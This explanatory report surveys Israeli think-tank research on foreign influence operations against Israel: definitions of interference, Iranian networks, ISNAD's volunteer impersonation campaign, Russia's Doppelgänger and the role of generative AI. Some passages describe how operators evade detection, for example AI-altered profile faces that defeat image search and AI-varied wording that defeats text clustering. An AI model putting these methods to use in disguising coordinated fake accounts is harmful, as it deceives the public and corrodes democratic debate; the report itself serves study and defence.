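# INSS research on cognitive warfare, disinformation and AI-assisted influence operations against Israel

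## What does INSS mean by cognitive warfare and foreign interference?

The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) is a research institute in Tel Aviv that advises Israel's policymakers and defence establishment. One of its subjects is cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to change how an adversary's public or leaders perceive events and make decisions. Most of its recent work on the subject concerns social media campaigns in which Iran, Russia or movements hostile to Israel try to shape what Israelis believe, usually under false identities. INSS studies these campaigns mainly as attacks on social cohesion and trust in state institutions, and it considers elections the most sensitive moment.

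David Siman-Tov, a senior researcher at INSS, has led much of this work. He spent twenty-five years in military intelligence, according to his INSS page, and is deputy head of the Institute for the Research of the Methodology of Intelligence (IRMI). IRMI was founded in 2016, belongs to the heritage centre of the Israeli intelligence community and draws mainly on serving and former intelligence officers. INSS and IRMI have jointly published two volumes on the subject. Much of the research therefore comes from people with experience inside the intelligence services, and its vocabulary reflects that experience.

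An influence operation is a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Its usual tool is the inauthentic account, a social media account whose operator pretends to be someone else. Attribution means establishing who is behind an account or campaign. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a typical case before Israel's October 2026 election. An account named "Daniel Omer" posted a picture of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and appeared to wish him the fate of Nicolae Ceausescu, the Romanian dictator executed by firing squad in 1989. Netanyahu's supporters shared the post as proof of incitement against him. FakeReporter, an Israeli non-governmental group that tracks fake accounts, concluded that the account appeared to belong to an Iranian operation.

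Many such accounts work in networks. The State Comptroller of Israel, the state's auditor, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for fake accounts that act together to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Some are bots, which are run automatically by software. Generative AI can now produce the text, images, sound or video that these accounts post.

### From the army's "cognitive campaign" to a European term

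The Hebrew word *toda'a*, which INSS translates as "cognition" or "consciousness", entered Israeli security language through the army. *A Rose By Any Other Name?* (Siman-Tov and Fridman, 2020) traces the idea of a "cognitive campaign" to the early 2000s, when the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) began to treat perceptions as part of the fighting. In 2005 the IDF set up a Centre of Cognitive Operations, whose doctrine described operations that change how an audience sees reality, feels or behaves.

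In its original sense, a cognitive campaign is something Israel conducts against others. The 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon included an early and not very successful attempt. The army attacked the town of Bint Jbeil partly because Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, had given a victory speech there in 2000, and it sent soldiers in with cameras to film the raising of the Israeli flag. The IDF Spokesperson's Unit then declined to publish the footage because it looked unprofessional.

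In INSS's *The First Cognitive War* (2016), Gabi Siboni still treated cognitive warfare as a military matter. He wrote that states and armed organisations were waging it on the internet, and recommended that the IDF build its own capabilities there, alongside its "kinetic" ones (physical force).

The emphasis had moved by 2018, when Western governments were taking steps against Russian interference in their elections. INSS convened a working group with officials from government ministries, the IDF and the intelligence community. Siman-Tov's *Disinformation Campaigns and Influence on Cognition* explains that the group concentrated on defence because Israel had several bodies for offensive cognitive work and almost none to protect its own public debate. The group named the danger "cognitive subversion", meaning covert information operations that widen a country's existing rifts and weaken confidence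 in its institutions. Siman-Tov also proposed that foreign intervention in public debate might count as illegitimate when it is covert, a boundary that would protect freedom of expression by leaving open speech alone.

His chapter appeared in *The Cognitive Campaign*, the first joint volume with IRMI. Its editors, retired brigadier general Yossi Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov (2019), define a cognitive campaign as the actions and tools that the parties to a struggle use to influence an audience's cognition or to prevent others from doing so. The definition applies to any side, and the volume accordingly covers Russian and Iranian information warfare as well as Israel's own campaigns over the Iranian nuclear programme and against "delegitimisation", the denial of Israel's right to exist or act as a state.

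INSS now calls the field "Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference" (FIMI), the European Union's term for manipulative, coordinated and mostly legal activity of this kind. The institute describes the field as the study of foreign operations that target Israel. This is narrower than the 2019 volume, which treated such operations as something every side does and devoted a good part of its contents to Israel's own campaigns.

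### Fridman's definition

Ofer Fridman of King's College London laid the conceptual groundwork for the distinction between influence and interference in *Defining Foreign Influence and Interference*, a January 2024 INSS article written for the second INSS–IRMI volume. He found that governments use the two words loosely. Australia separates them, the EU treats them as synonyms, and many official texts just add an adjective such as "malign".

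He starts from the claim that influence is always a means to an end. One actor uses its diplomatic, economic, military or other power to affect what another does, in pursuit of a political goal. This description covers both honest cooperation between allies and war, so foreign influence as such is a normal part of international relations.

The influencing actor then decides whether to act transparently, ambiguously or covertly. The target decides whether the influence is welcome, contested or prohibited. Welcome influence agrees with the target's norms and values, contested influence is legal but does not clearly fit its values, and prohibited influence breaks its laws. A democracy may tolerate contested influence for the sake of free speech, or decide that it needs a new law. Fridman defines foreign interference as foreign influence that the target perceives as contrary to its values, norms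 or laws.

Fridman's own example is foreign investment in infrastructure. Suppose a foreign company offers to finance a port.

| The investor's conduct | What it looks like | How the target may judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | The investor pursues the goals it has declared | Welcome, contested or prohibited |
| Ambiguous | The port could also serve goals the investor has not declared | Contested or prohibited |
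| Covert | The investor pursues undeclared goals | Usually prohibited, or a reason for new legislation |

A foreign company's fully open offer for a port can still be interference if the country's law keeps ports under domestic control. A neighbouring state with different laws might welcome the same company on the same terms. Openness therefore cannot separate influence from interference in Fridman's scheme, which differs on this point from the boundary Siman-Tov suggested five years earlier.

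Fridman thinks intent is no better a basis for defining interference. Many definitions depend on it. The US Department of Homeland Security, for instance, defines interference by its purpose of undermining American interests. Fridman objects that the target usually does not know the influencer's true intent, even when it invited the influence. Officials can check whether the port contract is legal, but not what the investor intends. The "Daniel Omer" post raises the same difficulty. Its text attacked Netanyahu, yet his supporters found it useful. Its operator may have wanted to harm him, to help him or only to make Israelis angrier with one another. Orpaz and Siman-Tov (2024) found in *Foreign Interference and Iranian Influence on Social Networks in Israel* that the Iranian networks of 2020–2022 favoured no single camp, which gives the last reading some precedent.

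Fridman adds that influence works only if it "resonates" with the target's interests and values (news about the Second World War would mean nothing to an Amazonian tribe that had never heard of it), and that interference grows as this resonance puts those values at greater risk. This makes interference a matter of degree, but his final definition is a yes-or-no test, and he gives no threshold for when the risk is high enough to count as interference. The missing threshold matters most for contested influence, the category that includes most social media campaigns.

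### The quarrel with rival terms

Fridman wanted his definition to replace several fashionable ones. "Hybrid warfare", popular in Europe since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, means the coordinated use of many instruments of power against an opponent's weak points. "Gray zone", the term Americans favour, means coercion that stays below the level at which a state would normally respond with force. Fridman objects that people present both terms as objective descriptions but apply them only to adversaries. Any state in a non-military confrontation uses several instruments at once. If China operates in the gray zone in the South China Sea, so does NATO when it pressures the Kremlin by means that will not provoke a Russian attack.

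He faulted FIMI for its narrowness. It covers information only, and real influence mixes information with money, diplomacy and much else.

Timo Lenk and Julian Neylan, writing in NATO StratCom COE's *Defence Strategic Communications* (2026), trace the European term FIMI to the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, which was looking for a concept that suited its mandate. "Fake news" and "disinformation" focused on whether a statement was false, and politicians had turned both into insults. FIMI focuses on behaviour, such as using fake personas or coordinating the amplification of posts, so even a true statement can be part of it. The service limited the term to foreign actors, which protected it from accusations of silencing critics at home.

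The concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) suits the Israeli cases well. INSS's *The ISNAD Campaign in the Israel–Iran War* applies it to ISNAD, a campaign in which thousands of volunteers pose as Israelis and post in Hebrew. A volunteer's post may contain nothing false and break no law, but it deceives readers about who wrote it.

By July 2026 Fridman had accepted the term FIMI, at least in practice. In *A Conceptual Failure*, Siman-Tov and Fridman (2026) urge Israel to adopt a national framework for countering FIMI that keeps Fridman's distinction, but they do not address his earlier objection. The term's narrow scope does little harm in an article about social networks and AI systems, and a shared vocabulary makes it easier to work with European governments. The term fits less well as the name of a whole research field, because the 2024 volume includes articles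 on influence through the economy and the port falls outside FIMI altogether.

In that article, Siman-Tov and Fridman criticise the terminology used by the State Comptroller of Israel. The Comptroller's report, *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), defines foreign influence as illegitimate action by which a foreign actor aims to harm a state covertly. Siman-Tov and Fridman reply that foreign influence is often legitimate, such as when international organisations fund projects for disadvantaged Israelis. The definition also requires intent and covertness, two tests that Fridman had rejected. Because it requires covertness, it would not cover an Iranian channel that threatened Israelis in Hebrew under its own name.

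### What the target's judgement gains and costs

A definition based on the target's own norms has the advantage of not requiring proof of what a foreign government secretly wants. It is also even-handed, since Russia may regard Western soft power as interference by the same standard that Western states apply to Russia. And it explains why friendly democracies disagree about particular cases.

Fridman's definition has considerable drawbacks, though, and he addresses them only in part. It treats the target country as if it had a single view of what counts as interference. He grants that national interests emerge from the interaction of government, domestic political forces and the public, but in a divided country these may not agree. One Israeli government might welcome a foreign grant to a civil rights group and the next might call it interference, even if the donor's conduct hadn't changed.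 Governments could also use the definition against their critics.

The definition also handles covert operations poorly. A target cannot perceive an operation as contrary to its values before noticing it, so the definition, read literally, counts a covert campaign as interference only once it is exposed. Asking how the target would judge the campaign if it knew about it could fix this, but that replaces a guess about the influencer with a guess about the target. The definition also makes it harder to compare cases over time, because a new law can raise their number even if foreign actors do exactly what they did before.

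Practitioners still treat intent as relevant. The preface to INSS's second joint volume, *השפעה והתערבות זרה כאתגר אסטרטגי ומודיעיני* (2024) (roughly, "Foreign influence and interference as a strategic and intelligence challenge"), describes a discussion INSS held in March 2024, mainly with former intelligence chiefs. One proposal was to distinguish between open and accepted foreign influence, covert domestic manipulation, and "malign" foreign influence, which promotes aims hostile to the target state. Considering intent makes sense for intelligence services, whose work includes assessing adversaries' intentions, but Fridman's test is better suited to legislators, who have to decide what to forbid whatever the motive.

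### Doubts within INSS

None of these definitions shows whether the operations work. Michael Milstein raised that question in *The Cognitive Campaign: Myth vs. Reality*, published in INSS's journal in April 2020. He complained that the field had no agreed definition and grouped very different activities together: subversion through fake news and election meddling, attempts to change a foreign public's beliefs, battlefield deception, and public diplomacy. Researchers had produced a great deal of theory but relatively few studies of results.

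Milstein found that attempts to change deep beliefs had mostly failed. The American effort to win "hearts and minds" in Iraq and Afghanistan ran into hostility and communal loyalties that its planners did not understand. Israel had broadcast in Arabic since the 1950s, run Arabic websites and handed out scented trees that mocked Nasrallah, with little visible effect on how Arab publics saw Israel. His evidence was opinion polls, media discourse and behaviour in the street, which he admitted was neither methodical nor fully accurate. Campaigns with a narrow aim, such as exposing Iran's nuclear work to bring international pressure on Tehran, had done better. He also warned against crediting messages with changes of mind that force had brought about by changing reality, as in the bombing of Hiroshima.

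Milstein wanted Israel to focus on defence against subversion and to expect much less from attempts to change how its neighbours think, though he said he did not reject the cognitive campaign. He doubts Israel's power to persuade Arabs but accepts that hostile subversion of democracies has a growing impact. His advice depends on this asymmetry, which he does not fully test. The two positions are compatible if it is easier to confuse people or inflame an existing quarrel than to convert them, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

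Such evidence is hard to get. Kuperwasser and Siman-Tov conceded in 2019 that counts of views and reactions are a poor measure of influence, and that even when opinion has visibly shifted, the causes are hard to separate. At the March 2024 discussion, the former intelligence chiefs returned to the problem. They asked whether today's digital operations affect Israelis enough to justify state action that might damage free expression, a question INSS records as the "elephant in the room". Those who pressed the point called this a choice between values and said the security services should not lead the debate.

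## How do the campaigns against Israelis work, and what has INSS shown?

### The Iranian networks of 2020–2022

Orpaz and Siman-Tov studied three groups of accounts whose operators posed as Israelis between 2020 and 2022, and concluded that Iran was behind most of them. One group imitated the Black Flags, a real protest movement against Netanyahu. In late 2020 Facebook removed 12 Facebook accounts, 2 pages and 307 Instagram accounts belonging to the imitators. About 9,500 people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The operators had made little effort. According to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, a dozen accounts used the names Leah and Ori, some profile pictures still had the Getty Images watermark, and some accounts with Hebrew names showed Arab women in hijab.

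In December 2020, the team that later became FakeReporter began hearing about a related operation, in which a stranger in protesters' WhatsApp groups asked for photographs of demonstrations. These were posted on a website falsely presented as part of the movement.

Other operators took the opposite side. ADUK (the Hebrew word for "devout") posed as an online association for ultra-Orthodox Jews. It published Shabbat times and questions of religious law alongside attacks on the police. It copied most of its Telegram posts from real ultra-Orthodox users. In March 2022 it posted more than 600 times, but its channel had only 770 followers.

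In the second half of 2021, when Naftali Bennett was prime minister, about ten fake accounts joined some 90 Facebook groups, more than half of them for Netanyahu supporters. Their operators befriended political activists and obtained some of their phone numbers. They also designed a demonstration invitation that combined photographs from the fake accounts with pictures of real activists, and activists shared it in groups connected to Netanyahu's party, Likud. Most of the operations in the study drew little response from Israelis, but this one needed few followers of its own because Israelis spread its material.

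### How researchers trace an account

A stolen profile picture, identical replies under many posts or activity that follows regular shifts may show that an account is fake, but not that a foreigner runs it, because an Israeli political consultant could produce all of these signs. To establish that an operator was foreign, Orpaz and Siman-Tov looked for mistakes in Hebrew, foreign phone numbers and confirmation from the platforms. They needed still more specific evidence to attribute an account to Iran.

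Much of the evidence pointing to Iran came from the stranger in the WhatsApp groups. He wrote broken Hebrew, used the reversed question mark of Persian (؟) and sent screenshots from a phone with a Persian interface. The screenshots also showed a time difference of an hour and a half, the gap between Israel and Iran. Most time zones differ by whole hours, so this considerably reduces the number of places he could have been writing from.

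Each clue has an innocent explanation. Arabic uses the same question mark, and many Israelis write Arabic. Immigrants make mistakes in Hebrew, and anyone can change the language or the clock on a phone. The combination is hard to explain innocently, although a careful impostor could fake that too.

Platforms have better evidence than outside researchers because they can see internet addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Facebook linked the Black Flags accounts it removed to people connected with EITRC, an IT company in Tehran, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed to the BBC that Iranians ran ADUK. Researchers have to take such statements largely on trust, and platforms often say only that an account operates from outside Israel. Orpaz and Siman-Tov concede that they could not be absolutely certain of foreign involvement unless someone had been in direct contact with the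 operators. They also worked mostly from screenshots because the platforms had already deleted much of the material, and this ruled out most statistical analysis.

They took sustained work across several platforms as a sign that a state was involved. This inference looks weaker than their others, because ISNAD has kept up such work for years, apparently with volunteers.

### ISNAD's volunteers

ISNAD grew out of a failed English-language campaign to draw attention to Gaza. Azeddine Dawidar, an Egyptian film-maker exiled in Turkey, launched that campaign a week after the Gaza war began in October 2023. About 4,000 of his followers joined the group, but by the end of the month he was complaining that only 15 had shared its material. On 18 December he redirected the campaign at Israel and switched to Hebrew. Michal Perach and Inbar Yasur, who followed it for eight months for INSS's second joint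 volume, write that the chance to work under a false identity "behind enemy lines" attracted the volunteers that the first attempt had lacked.

Dawidar wanted Israelis to press their government to end the war on terms that suited Hamas. According to INSS's *Islamist “Civilian” Influence Campaign Targeting Israel* (2024), by Siman-Tov and three colleagues, he believed Israelis were indifferent to Palestinian suffering, so he looked for arguments they were already making. The volunteers amplified the grief of bereaved families, the demands of the hostages' relatives and the opposition's criticism of Netanyahu.

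Volunteers need no Hebrew or technical skill for the daily work. A recruit contacts a manager, receives instructions for building an Israeli profile and spends two days on simple trial tasks. The managers then send out between 10 and 35 items every evening. They follow Israeli news and write the texts, and the volunteers paste them as replies under posts by journalists, politicians and news outlets. Dawidar calls this "flooding" and thinks people absorb a message through repetition.

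Machine translation gave the early volunteers away, so the managers began copying sentences from real Israelis. A Telegram bot now gives volunteers these sentences as ready-made replies, with Arabic translations so that they know what they are posting. Between tasks, they share Israeli news or football pictures to look ordinary. Some have posed as relatives or friends of hostages and of people killed in the fighting.

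INSS has better evidence on ISNAD than on any of the Iranian networks, because ISNAD recruits in public, Dawidar gives interviews, and early in the campaign outsiders gained access to a closed Telegram group where managers issued detailed instructions. Perach and Yasur compared those instructions with later posts on X and found that they often matched.

Who backs Dawidar is less clear. He once belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, says he has left it and denies that ISNAD has any party affiliation. An Arab research centre reported that exiled Brotherhood members run the campaign in coordination with Hamas, which ISNAD also denies. Perach and Yasur did not address whether there was a hidden sponsor because they had no means of investigating it. In his August 2025 article for INSS, Siman-Tov suggested that ISNAD's persistence and its other aims, such as agitating against the Egyptian government,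 might point to a hidden sponsor. But ideological commitment explains the persistence just as well, and he and his colleagues had stressed that commitment a year earlier.

### How large is ISNAD?

ISNAD's public following greatly overstates its working strength. Perach and Yasur collected several measures, which shrink quickly as the required effort grows.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Followers of the Telegram channel, October 2024 | about 50,000 |
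| Views of a typical message on the channel | about 7,000 |
| Members of the discussion group | about 5,000 |
| Members who had written in the group | about 2,000 |
| Participants in Dawidar's video call, July 2024 | about 400 |
| Active volunteers posing as Israelis on X | about 500–1,000 |
| Fake profiles on X, December 2023 to August 2024 | 300–1,000 |

Dawidar claimed that a tenth of the channel's followers took part in the impersonation, which would be about 5,000 people. Perach and Yasur consider this inflated. Their own range of 300 to 1,000 is also approximate, since elsewhere in the chapter they put the peaks at 600 to 1,200 profiles, and some volunteers run several. The State Comptroller takes the same range from their chapter, so it is not an independent estimate.

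Some volunteers do far more than others. In March 2024 ISNAD added an "offensive" branch, whose members attack Israel in Hebrew without pretending to be Israeli. Of roughly 2,000 profiles in that branch, a few dozen shared the campaign's messages hundreds of times each, while three quarters shared ten or fewer.

ISNAD's managers boasted of 800,000 Hebrew posts between the start of the war and March 2024. INSS found that this number agreed with independent measures and estimated that the posts made up about 2.5 percent of all Hebrew posts on X. The number is plausible because, spread over the ten or eleven weeks after the December launch, it comes to roughly 11,000 posts a day. That is between 11 and 36 a day for each of 300 to 1,000 profiles, which is close to the quota the managers set.

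But Israelis saw much less than 2.5 percent. X recognised most of the accounts as inauthentic and usually hid their replies behind an extra click. It also removed accounts in batches. In May 2024 researchers reported about 700 of them to X, which took them down, according to INSS's *Internet Civil War*. Volunteers called it a "massacre of Hebrew accounts", and the managers began helping them open new ones. Repeated removals reduced activity on X somewhat, but ISNAD expanded on Facebook and TikTok, where researchers find it harder to follow.

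### Finding accounts by their texts

Researchers could find the accounts because the campaigns relied on ready-made replies. For his August 2025 study, Siman-Tov started with phrases that recurred in posts from 13 June 2025, the first day of Israel's twelve-day war with Iran. AI tools grouped identical and nearly identical posts into clusters. Researchers treated accounts that repeatedly posted from the same cluster as suspects, then checked them more closely for other signs of a fake profile. They found hundreds of accounts on X and dozens on Facebook and TikTok.

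Clustering works because people seldom choose the same thirty words independently. It can still flag people outside the campaign, because protesters copy each other's slogans and ISNAD takes its sentences from real Israelis, so a cluster may well include the person who wrote the original. The closer examination should remove such people, but Siman-Tov reports no error rate. The method also misses volunteers who write their own posts, whom Perach and Yasur describe as the most dedicated. ISNAD has also adapted by using AI to vary its wording, and its accounts avoid following or reposting one another.

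With the war, the accounts Siman-Tov found began to write less about Gaza and more about missing shelters, traumatised children and a government that hid the damage. Several adopted right-wing identities and expressed sympathy for Netanyahu, although ISNAD had previously posed mainly as his opponents. Siman-Tov thinks ISNAD may be preparing to work on both sides of Israeli politics, as the Iranian networks had done.

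### After the ceasefire

The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 removed the demand that had united ISNAD. Siman-Tov and David (2026), in *The ISNAD Campaign Against Israel*, followed its Telegram channels, Dawidar's X account and various fake profiles until January 2026. Volunteers had become less active, and Dawidar now spoke of "sociological warfare", a long effort to wear down Israelis' trust in one another and in their institutions. He described it as the continuation of two years of armed struggle, alongside a campaign to isolate Israel from its allies and from Jews abroad.

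The messages changed accordingly. Fake accounts called for civil disobedience and even civil war, accused groups across the political spectrum of treason and presented emigration as the sensible choice. Siman-Tov and David give examples of these themes but do not count how often each appeared before and after the ceasefire, and they acknowledge that despair was an old theme. Dawidar's larger ambition was also old, since he already hoped in 2024 that tens of thousands of volunteers could break Israel up within two years. The new name may therefore have been chosen partly to keep volunteers occupied after the war.

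The changes in organisation are easier to document. ISNAD now requires recruits to submit identity documents and has separate units for influence, support and defence. "Unit 308" hunts for infiltrators, and volunteers report suspicious accounts through an app called BugHunter. The managers had reason to worry, because X had begun to show more information about where accounts come from. Stricter admission also threatens the research, because its best evidence comes from people who infiltrated the organisation. Another source of information about ISNAD is an Israeli indictment in which prosecutors accuse an Israeli citizen of helping to design and proofread material for an affiliated Telegram group.

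Siman-Tov and David also list typical features of the fake profiles, such as a first name used as a surname, or a personal description, which they say genuine Israeli accounts usually lack. These are weak clues on their own, since real people can also have a first name as a surname, as the study's co-author, Reut David, does.

ISNAD was active again when a new war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel* (2026), published by the Israeli news site Ynet, reports more than 2,300 posts and comments on X in ten days. X displayed them over 660,000 times, or fewer than 300 times per post. The article also reports a 160 percent rise in activity by networks linked to Iran and Hamas. It sources that figure only to "new research", without naming the researchers or explaining how they chose the accounts. The 230 posts a day can't be compared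 with the 11,000 a day of early 2024, because the older figure is ISNAD's claimed total output and the newer one may cover only the posts that were detected.

### Iranian operations during the Gaza war

Iran's operators continued to work with fewer, more carefully made accounts. In INSS's *Iranian Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference During the Swords of Iron War* (2024), Nitsan Yasur and Danny Citrinowicz examined seven operations active between October 2023 and May 2024. They based their attributions on press reports and statements by the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. These attributions have some outside support. Recorded Future (2024), a cybersecurity company, noted that Microsoft had linked one long-running campaign to a likely Iranian state actor, which agreed with the Shin Bet's findings on specific accounts.

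The operations supported opposite positions. "Fist" posed as a far-right group and incited against Arabs, while "Tears of War" called for a deal to free the hostages. "Second Israel" had earlier run accounts that supported gay rights and others that impersonated well-known rabbis and incited against gay people. Some Telegram channels that had stayed online after earlier exposure, including ADUK's, became active again.

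Several operators also used false job offers and private messages to persuade Israelis to hang posters, photograph demonstrators or carry packages. On 7 April 2024 a funeral wreath arrived at the home of Liri Elbag, a hostage who was still alive, with a card that mourned her and said the country came first. Israelis from different camps accused each other of sending it. The Shin Bet then traced the order to Iranian operators, who had contacted an Israeli florist from an account connected to their fake hostage campaign. Google searches for "Elbag" jumped that day. Searches measure attention, not opinion, but the evidence linking the operators to a public quarrel is unusually complete in this case.

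A second incident is less clearly linked to Iran. In the first days of the war, an Iranian channel called "Aryeh Yehuda News Flashes" spread false reports that hospitals were treating Palestinian terrorists. On 11 October, far-right football fans tried to break into a ward at Sheba Hospital after hearing such a report. Yasur and Citrinowicz present the two together but do not show that the fans heard the report from the Iranian channel.

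### Russia's Doppelgänger

Doppelgänger is a Russian operation that imitates the websites of well-known news outlets and uses fake accounts to spread links to the imitations. *Russian Influence in Israel During the War in Gaza* (INSS, 2024), by Ophir Barel, Vera Michlin-Shapir and Milàn Czerny, counts about 80 of the operation's Hebrew articles from November 2023 to March 2024. Many blamed the United States for Israel's losses. On one November night, over 2,000 fake X accounts published 3,000 posts with links to such articles. The operation can be attributed to Russia without relying on language mistakes, because the EU has sanctioned two Russian IT companies for creating the websites, and the security company ClearSky found code in the websites that also appeared in attacks by hackers from Russian military intelligence.

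Barel and colleagues tried to measure how far the false claim that Ukraine had passed weapons to Hamas spread. They used the "breakout scale" of Ben Nimmo, an expert on influence operations at Meta, which has six levels, from posts that stay on one platform to effects in the physical world. During the first week of the war, the claim circulated on several platforms, which is level 3. It then faded, but rose to level 4, mainstream media, when the television channel Kan reported on it in late October. By early December it was back at level 1.

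Barel and colleagues count the broadcast as a Russian success, but they do not show that Kan took the story from Russian accounts. The scale records where a claim appears, regardless of who put it there or whether people believe it. Readers of one Telegram channel for people from the former Soviet Union reacted to the Russian version with angry and mocking emojis, while many users on X used the broadcast to argue about Netanyahu.

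The same thing happened when Doppelgänger changed sides. In July 2025 its Hebrew Facebook posts began to attack Netanyahu in the name of his opponents. *The Shin Bet Must Confront Russian Political Interference in Israel* (2025), from another Israeli think tank, the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), counts 56 such posts out of 70. They drew more comments than the earlier posts, mostly from people insulting the supposed "leftists" behind them. If anything, the visible reaction favoured Netanyahu, and JISS says the operators may have wanted this. It judges the overall effect to be limited.

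### What a sample of detected accounts can show

A set of detected accounts shows that an operation exists, what it posts and how its accounts coordinate. If the accounts were identified correctly, their number also gives the operation's minimum size. The total remains unknown because each method detects only a particular kind of account. Clustering finds accounts that repeat themselves, and checking for language errors finds those run by careless operators. A fall in detections may mean that a campaign has shrunk or that its operators have become better at hiding. Private messages, which were so important in the Iranian cases, rarely appear in such samples.

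Showing that the posts changed opinions is harder still. Barel and colleagues note that researchers disagree even on whether to count views or reactions. ISNAD also repeats what some Israelis already think, so a reader who agrees with a fake post may have agreed before seeing it. A researcher would have to compare similar people who had and had not seen the posts, or question the same people before and after, and none of these studies does either.

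INSS has therefore assessed how visible ISNAD was. Siman-Tov concluded that the campaign appeared to have failed to enter Israeli media discussion during the June 2025 war, largely because the public was preoccupied with missile strikes and Iranian espionage. In February 2026, Siman-Tov and David found too little data to measure the campaign's effect on public debate, though it seemed less present in the mainstream media than during the Gaza war.

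Established Israeli voices have given messages from fake accounts an audience that the accounts lacked. The news site Ma'ariv quoted a fake profile called "Don Alexander", and a call to kidnap the prime minister's wife came up in a cabinet discussion. In March 2026 the right-wing influencer Yoav Eliassi, who has hundreds of thousands of followers, shared a post by the fake profile "Nira Levy" that called for Netanyahu's assassination. He believed that a real opponent had written it.

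Totals are therefore a poor guide to harm. During the 2020 protests, a senior police officer went on television and read out a call for violence against the police. The call came from a single post by a fake account posing as a protest organisation.

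## What has generative AI changed?

In July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared, INSS held a conference on generative AI. Speakers focused on the army, the labour market and Israel's place in the international race, and only briefly discussed influence campaigns. According to INSS's summary, *Generative AI and National Security*, managing director Tamir Hayman, a retired major general, warned that foreign campaigns could use deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video of events that did not happen). Ordinary people might not recognise the resulting story as false, and it could deepen polarisation in Israeli society.

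The Gaza war began ten weeks later. In INSS's *Deep Fake in Swords of Iron*, published that November, Yael Ram and Liran Antebi argued that a fake's influence depends mainly on how widely it spreads, and less on its quality or how easy it is to make. One of their examples is an AI-made picture of a baby in the rubble of Gaza. It had been in use since February 2023, long before the war, but became famous only when pro-Palestinian users shared it, demonstrators carried it on placards and the French newspaper *Libération* put it on its cover. Deepfake speeches by Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, by contrast, had no significant effect on the course of the war in Ukraine.

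The paper has weaker evidence on how much of the false material was made with AI. It cites the head of CBS News, who said that only a tenth of more than 1,000 videos sent to the newsroom were genuine, but the rest could include old footage with new captions. The Israel Internet Association later produced more useful figures for the June 2025 war with Iran. It found that AI had generated one in five of the false items that fact-checkers examined and 41 percent of the false visuals, Levaton reports in *AI tools supercharge foreign influence campaigns targeting Israelis on social media*. Some videos showed Israeli soldiers surrendering or anti-war protests that never happened. Most of the false items, however, were made without AI. These proportions may not hold for everything Israelis saw, because fact-checkers choose what to examine. The figures also do not show how widely each item spread.

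Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence. In October 2023 Netanyahu's official X account posted a photograph of an infant whom Hamas had burned to death. The detection tool AI or Not wrongly classified it as AI-generated. The company behind the tool corrected the result, but Ram and Antebi write that by then people who denied the massacre had another argument.

### Fluent Hebrew and untraceable faces

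AI has made a bigger difference to fake profiles. Siman-Tov told Levaton that operators can now avoid the language mistakes that used to give them away, and that AI-generated text and images look authentic to an untrained eye.

FakeReporter found a network of this kind in late 2024. Ynet's *The network of fake online profiles targeting Israeli society* describes about 60 profiles, mostly on Facebook, that had published over 18,000 posts. Many of the profiles posted in fluent Hebrew. The operators used AI to alter the face in the "Liyal Tal" profile's picture so that image searches, which had exposed earlier accounts, would not find the original. They also backdated posts to give profiles a history and wrote about food and art.

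The network still made old mistakes. "Avraham Moshe" used a photograph of the Swedish singer Maher Zain, "Maya Lipschitz" sometimes confused masculine and feminine forms, and the reversed Persian question mark turned up again. But FakeReporter's head, Achiya Schatz, could not say whether the operators were Iranians or allies of Iran. He judged the network to be foreign partly because of its links to networks that security bodies had already identified. This suggests that AI may hinder attribution more than detection. Researchers can often still tell that a profile is fake, but a profile in good Hebrew gives them much less evidence of who runs it.

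Schatz said the network had reached hundreds of thousands of Israelis. FakeReporter's figures are 979,000 people in 89 anti-government groups and 121,000 in 11 pro-Netanyahu groups. These look like combined memberships, which count a person once for each group they joined and include members who never saw a post. The reactions of real Israelis with large audiences are better evidence of the network's reach. The influencer Yoav Eliassi shared a post by the fake "Sara Aviram", and an AI-generated image of Netanyahu shooting a hostage spread widely. Both cases fit Ram and Antebi's argument about distribution.

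The purpose of a network can be as unclear as its operator. In 2025 the newspaper *Haaretz* exposed a Facebook group that imitated a popular Israeli cooking forum, "Mothers Cook Together", alongside pages offering blessings and daily psalms. Levaton writes that the pages published AI images of soldiers, farmers and invented military funerals, then moved followers into WhatsApp groups that collected personal data. Private investigators connected the pages to foreign phone numbers and to earlier operations in Eastern Europe. Researchers feared the groups would act like similar prayer groups in Romania, which had turned to pro-Russian campaigning just before an election. Meta removed the Israeli groups before any such campaigning began, and their activity until then was also consistent with harvesting data for fraud.

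AI could also make it harder to detect influence operations by searching for repeated text, a method INSS used against ISNAD in June 2025. A language model can write a hundred versions of one reply that mean the same thing but share few phrases. Researchers could group posts by meaning instead, but they would then wrongly flag more Israelis who simply hold that opinion.

Fake accounts' behaviour is harder to disguise than their appearance. When about 100 fake X accounts attacked the politician Ofer Winter in 2026, FakeReporter found that they had published more than half of their posts within a single hour, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Fake X accounts targeting People of Israel leader Ofer Winter removed*. An expert interviewed by the Norwegian fact-checking site Faktisk.no advises researchers to look primarily at what accounts do. He criticised Cyabra, an Israeli company, for publishing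 counts of fake profiles without enough detail for others to verify them, and warned that false positives are not unusual. That warning becomes more important as fake profiles look more like real ones.

### Fewer people, and Israeli operators

ISNAD needed managers to write texts and hundreds of volunteers to paste them. One person with a language model can now write replies for many profiles, each in a slightly different voice, and generate the profiles' faces. This saves more labour in varying the posts than in producing many of them, since ISNAD's volunteers had already produced enormous numbers by copying. An ordinary election campaign can now run such a network too.

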